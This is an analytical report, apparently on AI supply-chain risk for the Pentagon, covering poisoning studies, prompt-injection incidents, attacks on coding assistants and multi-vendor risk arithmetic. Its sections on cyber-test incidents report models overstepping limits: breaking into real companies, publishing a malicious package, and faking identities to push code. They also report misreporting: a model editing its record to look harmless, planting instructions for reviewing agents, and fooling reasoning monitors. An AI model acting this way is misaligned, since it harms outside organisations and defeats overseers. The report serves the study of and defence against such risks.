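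Waiting a month to install the infected Orion update would not have protected a customer, because the back door stayed hidden for most of a year. In the Falcon crash, a two-hour delay in installing the file would have been enough, since everyone noticed the failure within minutes.

Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon as a precaution, but that setting did not cover the small files. OpenAI's classifiers for the Pentagon create a similar gap, since tests of a model do not cover filters that the company updates separately. CrowdStrike responded by releasing these files in stages, so that a bad one reaches a small group first.

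### The rules that followed, and their withdrawal

The Pentagon sped up its own networks' move to zero trust, a design that assumes an intruder is already present. Each user, device and program must keep proving that it may see a particular piece of data, even after being approved for the network. McKeown and colleagues argued that this would stop an intruder from moving freely between machines. Zero trust should help, but a network management tool still needs broad rights to do its job, and a back door in the tool would have the same rights.

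President Biden's executive order of May 2021 led the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue a rule in September 2022 requiring suppliers to state in writing that they develop software securely. The government approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Among other things, suppliers had to attest that they protected the systems on which they built their software, which SolarWinds had failed to do.

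The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the secure software attestation form into federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Then, on January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded the requirement, calling the process "unproven and burdensome" and saying the process had ignored insecure hardware (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Each agency now sets its own requirements (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Agencies may still ask for the form or for a list of a product's components, but they don't have to (Morrison Foerster, *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

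OMB's complaint about paperwork had some merit, since companies assessed themselves and a component list would not have revealed Sunburst, which was inside one of SolarWinds' own files. The claim that the form was burdensome is weaker. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the industry group SAFECode, Lipner said that any company with a mature security program could almost certainly meet the requirements. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form asked for too little. Small companies may have found the requirements harder to meet, and the military depends on software from a few of them.

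A written promise is also more useful if a false one has consequences. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's weaknesses and its response to the attack, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025). The court rejected most of the case but let fraud claims proceed over the company's "Security Statement", which described its security practices, as Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports.

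A settlement in principle, announced in July 2025, fell through. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good, before any jury had decided whether the statement was false. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that SolarWinds and Brown only had to give up any claims against the government arising from the lawsuit. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of its discretion. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* argues that the remaining claims would have been hard to prove. Brown had not drafted the statement, and the company had published it for customers almost a year before it had any public investors.

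The government can also punish false promises under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from suppliers that deceive it. Pentagon officials pointed the Senate to a 2019 settlement in which Cisco resolved claims that it had sold agencies video surveillance software with known flaws. The act is better suited to a signed statement to an agency than securities law is to a claim on a web page, so OMB gave up some of its leverage over suppliers when it made the form optional.

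### How far the comparison holds for AI vendors

SolarWinds was a victim of the Sunburst compromise, which required no ill will from anyone at the company. Unlike Anthropic, SolarWinds never received a supply chain risk designation. If the Pentagon replaces a vendor it distrusts with one it likes, a foreign intelligence service can still break into the new vendor.

| | Orion in 2020 | Model on the vendor's servers | Sealed copy of a model |
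|---|---|---|---|
| Update channel | Customers downloaded updates from SolarWinds | The vendor changes the model for everyone | Staff bring in each new version and test it |
| Signing | Valid signature on an altered program | Customers have no file to check | A fingerprint shows that the file is the vendor's |
| Rights on the network | Broad access to devices | Whatever the surrounding software allows | Whatever the surrounding software allows |
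| Dormancy | 12 to 14 days | Could depend on a date or phrase in a request | Could depend on a date or phrase in a request |
| Inspection | Engineers could read the altered code | Only the vendor can examine the weights | The government can examine the weights but cannot read them like code |
| Way out | The internet | The vendor's own systems | None, if the network is isolated |

The weakness in signing applies to AI models almost unchanged, because a fingerprint cannot reveal tampering that happened before the vendor computed it. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different login details and compares the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. A vendor can do this with the programs around a model, but the method works less well for the model itself. Training a frontier model is expensive, and two training runs normally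 produce different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

An altered model would usually have fewer privileges than Orion had. The ordinary software that loads the weights and passes requests to them is closer to Orion, because a back door there could use whatever privileges the server has. Vendors and contractors update that software too, and engineers can inspect it with the methods they used on Sunburst.

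Dormancy is harder to compare because Sunburst timed its waiting period by the date on its own file, whereas a model has no clock. But chat software often includes the current date in the model's standing instructions, and a request may name a place or unit. Either could in principle trigger a hidden behavior long after the Pentagon had finished testing the model.

AI models differ most from Orion in how hard an altered version would be to understand. Once FireEye had one infected file, its engineers could translate it back into readable code and list all 18 commands that the back door accepted. They also published ways to recognize it, which helped other organizations search their own networks. A fingerprint would make every copy of a bad model just as easy to find, but it would be harder to work out what the model had learned to do, because almost every number in it may differ between two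 versions and no method yet turns those differences into a full list of behaviors. Investigators could test the model for years and still not know whether they had found every behavior.

Sabotage of a military AI model might never be detected. Sunburst's operators were discovered because they wanted documents and had to log in to get them. A model altered to rank one type of missile launcher slightly too low would leave no suspicious login or newly registered phone, and its errors would look like ordinary mistakes.

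Isolating a network protects against a tampered model more than it first appears. SolarWinds concluded that Sunburst could do nothing on servers without internet access because it needed instructions. Internet access also let the intruders pick 100 targets out of thousands and switch off the malware on the rest. Someone who tampered with a model bound for an isolated network would have to plan everything in advance, without knowing which units would use it or what they would ask. A narrow trigger might never occur, while a broad one would make the model misbehave in front of many people, including its testers.

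That protection weakens wherever a model can connect to outside systems. Gemini's web searches on GenAI.mil, for example, can send information out as well as bring it in.

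## How a model or its tools can become the compromised part

The SolarWinds intruders had to break into a company and tamper with its build server, but compromising an AI system can be easier. An outsider can plant text that a developer later uses for training, or hide instructions in a document that a model will read. An intruder can also alter the software around the model, much as the Russians altered SolarWinds' Orion software. Even without an intruder, a model can do damage by completing its task in a way its operators would have forbidden. In each case, the harm depends largely on the model's access rights.

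| Route | What must be true | Likely harm if the model can only read | Likely harm if it can also write and run actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | An outsider's text gets into the training data, and its effect survives later training | Bad answers when a trigger appears | Bad edits or commands when a trigger appears |
| Hidden instructions | The model reads an outsider's text and treats part of it as a command | A slanted summary | Altered, deleted or leaked files |
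| Tampered assistant or add-on | An intruder changes the software around the model, and users install the change | Theft of whatever the user shows the assistant | Control of whatever the user's account can reach |
| Misbehaving model | A forbidden method would finish the task, and nothing blocks it | A misleading answer | Unapproved actions in other systems |

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, an attacker publishes documents that teach the model a hidden behavior tied to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model works normally until the trigger appears.

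Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, for example 0.1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

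For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Controlling 0.1 percent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, so the finding means that far more people could carry out the attack.

In smaller experiments, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, so that models would answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. If a military unit downloads a model and trains it further on its own maintenance records, anyone who can write to those records could add poisoned examples, and the unit probably has fewer people checking its data than a large AI company does.

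The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. A trillion-parameter model is 77 times as large as the largest one tested. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach, and nobody has shown that so few documents could make a model rank one type of missile launcher slightly too low. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German trigger, and commercial models go through a lot of later training. An attacker also can't be sure that a developer will collect the pages or that its filters will let them through.

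An air gap might not keep a trigger out. Maven takes in intercepted signals, for example, and an enemy could put a trigger in its own radio transmissions. If a trigger made the model write gibberish, the analyst would see the failure at once and could read the transcript instead. A trigger that made an agent ignore its restrictions would be dangerous if the agent could change target records or run commands.

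### Hidden instructions in documents

A language model receives everything as text, so although developers train it to give priority to its operators' instructions, no firm barrier stops it from following instructions in an attached document. In an attack that security engineers call prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where the model will read them, such as in a web page, an email or a comment in source code. The attacker doesn't need access to the vendor or the network.

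In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could have made the assistant send out data from a user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

AI agents can also write such instructions themselves. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions for other coding assistants that might review its code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no harm from the attempt.

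A contractor could hide a sentence in a proposal telling any AI that reads it to praise the proposal. An officer using GenAI.mil might get an overly favorable summary but could still notice the weaknesses by reading the proposal. An agent connected to the officer's mailbox could do more damage if the hidden sentence told it to forward rival bids. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. An isolated network removes the last of these, but an agent with write access could still delete or falsify records.

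Cross-domain filters offer limited protection because a valid file can contain a hostile instruction in plain English. Developers have made models better at ignoring such instructions, but a model that resists 99 percent of attempts would still obey about ten in a thousand hostile documents. That error rate would be fine for a spam filter, but for an agent that can issue supply orders, it is safer to require a person's approval for any action prompted by an outsider's document.

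### Attacks on coding assistants

Besides its model, a coding assistant includes an editor extension or command-line program, the packages that program depends on, and connections to other systems. An intruder can alter any of these parts without touching the model's weights. The attack works if the intruder gets into the release process and users install the altered version, and many programs install updates automatically.

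In July 2025 someone got a change into the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers. The change instructed the assistant to erase users' files and delete their cloud resources. Amazon included it in an official release of an extension with more than 900,000 installations. The company said an error in the inserted code had kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's weak security.

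In February 2026, an unknown person published an altered version of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding assistant. It installed another AI agent on users' computers and was downloaded about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Shortly before, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described a weakness in how Cline used an AI model to sort bug reports. A hidden instruction in a report's title could help an outsider obtain the keys for publishing new versions, and the intruder probably exploited that weakness. The damage was small because the added agent was a legitimate product, but the same access could have been used to install something much more harmful.

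Vendors can also cause security problems by accident, with no attacker involved. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* describes how a routine update of Claude Code accidentally included the assistant's full source code, about 512,000 lines. Developers copied it within hours. The leak could help attackers look for flaws, though it did not give anyone control of users' computers. It also shows that even a well-funded AI company can release an update without noticing everything it contains.

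An assistant often runs with the developer's permissions, so an altered one could copy passwords or quietly change code the developer is about to submit. The Pentagon's rule on approved tools helps because staff can vet each version before installing it, but it may not protect contractors who write commercial products on their own computers.

### Claude's attacks on real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

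Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open by mistake.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning (the text a model writes before it acts) that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

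Mythos 5 found setup instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding an email service that did not require one. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used login details taken from that company to get further into its systems.

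Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks were set to 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusions.

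Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, concluding in a longer assessment that the models had shown "biased reasoning", reading the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with added evidence that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it.

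In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in records its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In all four cases the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

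Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models on simulated networks. AISI deliberately switched the internet on and the developers' cyber filters off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In ten of the runs, the models took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

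In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its account details in public for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

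The test design contributed to this. Errors in some task descriptions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the test's limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in simulation. They took the model's summary of its progress just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

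After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample even after all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. The seventh, Opus 5.5, held back, possibly because it more often recognized that it was being tested.

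Asking a model about its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them during a long task. An agent could correctly say whether it may alter another unit's records and still break that rule after six hours of failing to finish a job.

Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they would have missed the PyPI attack because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that blocked harmful actions as they happened did much better. AISI discovered its own incident through an ordinary security alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Military defenders already watch for such traffic and can cut an agent's connection without understanding its reasons.

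### Evidence that the risk is low

Tests in other settings have been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined four models working as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. That work is closer to ordinary military programming than a hacking contest is.

In a later round, AISI gave models work in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. But Opus 4.7 is also the model that knowingly attacked a real company in Anthropic's exercise, so a good result on one kind of misbehavior is weak evidence about another.

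In February, Anthropic estimated a "very low" risk of its models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions. It raised the estimate to "low" after the incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly.

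METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, broadly agreed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

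Models' limited abilities become less reassuring with each new release. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The Pentagon wants the latest models within 30 days of release, so a judgment about July's models could be out of date by the time staff start using newer ones.

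### How far this applies to military systems

None of these incidents took place in a defense system. The models were doing hacking exercises, most ran without their usual filters, and all of them could reach the internet. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The test rates also don't show how often it would happen in a defense system. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500 in its first search, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one Mythos 5 run in five. The difference probably comes mostly from the test conditions, and an office assistant on GenAI.mil works under conditions unlike those of either test.

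Offensive cyber operations are the closest military equivalent to a capture-the-flag exercise, but the target is a real enemy network. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed them, so a military team could give a model such a task. A model that was careless about boundaries could then attack a hospital or an ally that shared a service provider with the enemy.

Some protections that these tests lacked may also be missing on classified networks. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three main attacks, but the equivalent software on Claude Gov could only score requests, not block them. OpenAI controls the filters on its classified deployment, which could be an advantage.

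An agent on an isolated military network cannot publish a package on PyPI, and one on GenAI.mil would struggle to create a fake reviewer to vouch for it because every user needs a smart identity card. These defenses are weaker against an agent that already has legitimate access to several systems, since it would not need fake accounts to edit a record its operators meant it to leave alone. AISI (2026) wants test environments to prevent harm even if a model behaves unexpectedly, which would be a sensible standard for military agents too.

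### Speculative risks and plain unreliability

Some critics think AI companies focus on dramatic dangers and neglect ordinary ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticized the companies' risk forecasts for the Pentagon on these grounds and wants independent assessments instead. After the summer's break-ins, she questioned in The Intercept whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help the Pentagon build safeguards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk. They favor ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and tight permissions.

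The military evidence partly supports this view. Maven's older image models misidentified many objects, and the Minab school strike apparently began with an outdated record. Neither problem required a scheming model, and looking for one may leave people less time to check old target records. The break-ins can also be seen as an ordinary mistake by test engineers, who left a connection open.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, drew the opposite lesson. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites the break-ins as real-world evidence of a growing danger. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face one partly through luck, and he expects much worse if companies keep racing. He no longer has a commercial reason to make Claude sound powerful, but he was about to join METR, whose work matters more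 if he is right.

The two sides disagree more about the future than about what to do now. A model that attacks a stranger because it misjudged the limits of its task is plainly unreliable, and narrow permissions help whether or not one expects something worse later. The disagreement matters for testing. An average error rate can show whether a model identifies trucks well enough, but finding rare, severe misbehavior requires long test tasks with tempting shortcuts and close attention to the worst runs. A test office with a few dozen staff may have to choose which to do first. Accuracy should probably come first for a tool that marks targets, but the worst runs matter more for an agent with broad rights to run commands.

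Khlaaf's demand for independent assessment is the strongest part of her argument, and the incidents support it because Anthropic's first explanation was more favorable to its models than its second. METR partly meets this demand. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to records and staff. But it needs the companies' cooperation, whereas the Pentagon can make access a condition of a contract.

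### The response in Washington

The White House responded partly in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on August 5 that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies offered ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Lawmakers criticized the strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may be justified for the details of a software flaw that other models could exploit. It is harder to justify for the general rules, because Congress and the public then can't judge whether the measures would have prevented the summer's break-ins.

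The Pentagon went ahead with its plans and added ChatGPT Mil and Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31, 41 days after OpenAI's disclosure. That is defensible for a platform whose models mostly read and draft text. The department's September software instruction requires human review of AI-written changes to critical functions. This would help against a misbehaving coding agent, although officials had probably written most of the instruction before the incidents.

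Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out closer monitoring and stricter conditions for outside testers. The company also added a pre-release test in which the model faces a challenge it cannot solve by permitted means. The Pentagon could easily copy that test. Before giving an agent new rights, a unit could set it a task with no permitted solution in a replica of the unit's network, leave a forbidden shortcut open, and see whether the agent stops and reports the problem. Newer models might recognize the setup as a test, as AISI and Anthropic have both found, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

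## What one compromise could reach

An intruder who took over a model, a platform or a supplier could do roughly what that component is allowed to do. The table shows the five access rights for each of the military's main AI integrations. The first three columns list what the tool or the people running it can access, and the last two list who can change or stop the model. "Unknown" means that neither the Pentagon nor the supplier has published enough to tell.

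| Integration | Read data | Write data | Run actions | Change the model | Stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Uploaded files, web pages and, for some users, War Data Platform records | Drafts and files inside the platform | Several steps inside the platform; links to other programs unknown | Vendors supply versions and the Pentagon admits them | The Pentagon; unknown whether a vendor can |
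| Maven's language-model layer | Uploaded documents, detections and disclosure rules | Summaries and plans; target records unknown | Unknown; people order the strikes in every published account | Vendors supply versions; unknown who installs them | Whoever runs the servers; unknown whether a vendor can |
| Coding assistants | The project's code, and often its test results | Branches and merge requests | Tests, build tools and whatever else the account allows | The vendor, unless the Pentagon holds the copy | The team can disconnect; the vendor can stop a model it hosts |
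| Code translation | Old source code | New source code, and often its tests | Compilers and tests | Unknown, because the military has not named the models it uses | Unknown |
| Vendor engineers on site | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI can update its filters; unknown whether its on-site staff may | Unknown |

The row for vendor engineers is nearly empty because the government blacked out the oversight section of the OpenAI amendment that provides for them. They probably have some access, because it is hard to set up an assistant for a headquarters without seeing some of its data and changing some of its settings.

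A compromise in one row of the table could also spread to another. According to CSIS, neither the government nor its suppliers have confirmed that AI agents write Maven's code. In March, though, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding. If agents do write Maven's code, an intruder who altered the coding assistant could reach Maven's 100,000 users without breaking into Maven itself.

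### Rights that combine badly

Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. The clearest case is a model that reads outsiders' text and can also run commands, because an attacker can hide an instruction in the text and use the model's account to carry it out. The table lists Maven's permission to run commands as unknown, which is probably its most important gap because Maven takes in intercepted enemy signals.

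A unit can use separate models to read email and place orders. One model reads a contractor's email and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a part number and a date. Ordinary software checks the fields, and a second model that never sees the email places the order. A hostile sentence in the email then cannot reach the second model, although a false part number still could. This works for routine orders but much less well for intelligence reports, whose content seldom fits into fixed fields.

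If a coding agent or translation tool can write code and edit its tests from the same account, a person or a separate system should control releases. Similarly, an administrator who can replace a model's weights should not also keep the official fingerprints.

### The arithmetic of several vendors

The Pentagon mainly addresses dependence on one supplier by buying from several. Simple probability shows when that helps. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has published a sound estimate of how often intruders take over AI vendors.

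If each of *n* vendors independently has a chance *p* of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that all of them are compromised that year is *p*^*n*, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With three vendors and a *p* of 2 percent, the chance that all three are compromised in the same year is 0.0008 percent, or about once in 125,000 years. The chance that at least one is compromised is 5.9 percent, or about once in 17 years.

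The vendors may also share a layer, such as a portal, a cloud or an integrator's platform. The military then loses every model if that layer fails or if all the vendors fail. If the shared layer's chance of failing, *q*, is 1 percent, the chance of losing every model is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*^*n*).

| Vendors | All vendors fail | All vendors fail, or the shared layer does | At least one vendor fails |
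|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.98% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.04% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1.0008% | 5.9% |
| 8 | Practically zero | 1% | 14.9% |

A second vendor cuts the chance of losing everything from about 3 percent to about 1 percent. Six more vendors hardly change it, because the 1 percent risk from the layer they all share remains. Once there are two vendors, halving the shared layer's risk helps more than adding any number of others. Each additional shared layer also adds risk. With four at 1 percent each, the chance that at least one fails is 3.9 percent, which is higher than the 3 percent risk of relying on one vendor and one shared layer.

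The last column matters most when any single vendor can do damage across the whole network. If three vendors' agents can all write to the same supply records, an intruder needs to take over only one of them, and the danger is almost three times the danger with one vendor. Similarly, a planner who pastes a document into three vendors' models to compare the answers gives it three chances to leak.

If instead each vendor serves a third of the users and can reach nothing else, the expected loss is the same as with one vendor, 2 percent of the network a year, because failures come three times as often and each does a third of the damage. But the worst case is much milder. A headquarters can probably fight with two-thirds of its tools, so a military should usually accept more small failures to avoid a total one.

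### Failures with a common cause

The formula *p*^*n* assumes that the vendors fail independently, an assumption reliability engineers have long distrusted. A nuclear plant may have three backup pumps, but a single flood or wrong maintenance manual can disable all three. In the 1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which assigns a share β of each component's failures to causes that disable every component at once. The chance that all *n* components fail is then about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

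Engineers who lack better data often set β at around 10 percent. At that value, three vendors that each have a 2 percent risk of failure have a 0.2 percent chance of all failing together, which is 250 times the chance if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth vendor would barely lower that chance. Common causes limit how far the risk can fall, just as the shared layer does, but they are harder to find because network diagrams don't show them.

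Keeping the designers apart does not remove common causes of failure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. When they ran the versions on a million test inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

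Language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, they would match a third of the time if they chose wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

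An analyst who asks ChatGPT and Grok the same question and trusts any answer they agree on could therefore miss more than half of the cases where both are wrong. Free-text answers may match less often than multiple-choice ones, and the models in that study are older than those the Pentagon now uses. But the finding about the most accurate models is worrying because the Pentagon wants to buy those models.

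β is probably high for mistakes such as misreading a regulation and lower for intrusions, because breaking into OpenAI does not give an attacker Google's passwords. Intrusions can still have a common cause, such as a flaw in an open-source library that several vendors use to run their models. Poisoned training data falls in between, since several developers may collect the same 250 poisoned web pages.

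Tricks for getting past a model's refusals can also carry over to other models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that defeated the safety training of open models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings often worked against GPT-3.5 but seldom against Claude 2. This difference favors using several vendors, because a trick that works on one model may fail on another.

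### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its systems has already been one real test of its dependence on a vendor. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the memo that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sent in early March. The memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists". Alper's (2026) *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* reports that officials were to start with systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defense.

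The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, and Davies's 180 days on September 2. On April 2, Davies sent a nearly identical memorandum that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memorandum no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Judge Lin had blocked the California measures a week earlier.

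The Pentagon had a new supplier under contract weeks before it had a replacement model in service. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American. But on March 17 Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

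Maven was among the first systems to move. On September 10 Michael told reporters that its work had moved "months ago". Together with Stanley's estimate, this suggests that the change took two to five months from the day of the ban. CSIS reports that Palantir describes its software as able to work with many companies' models, and Maven's quick move supports this claim. Every model in Maven depends on the layer that makes the models easy to swap.

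Vincent reported that Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael led the fight with Anthropic and has reason to praise the replacements. Still, models improve so quickly that a newer one could well have beaten the Claude version Maven had been using.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished moving its classified work. On September 10, Michael said about 90 percent had moved and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. But the Russian news site BFM.ru had already reported 90 percent on August 26, so either the last tenth was moving slowly or the number was a rough guess. Michael also did not specify whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If the last tenth included a nuclear planning tool, it could matter more than much of what had already moved.

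Complete removal may not have been the goal. A presidential memorandum in June made room to exempt Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA was already using, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

Contractors were harder to reach. Alper reported that the March memorandum gave contracting officers 30 days to notify them, but the Air Force did not issue its order until May 21. On July 9, when 98 of the 180 days had passed, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Some contractors had heard earlier.

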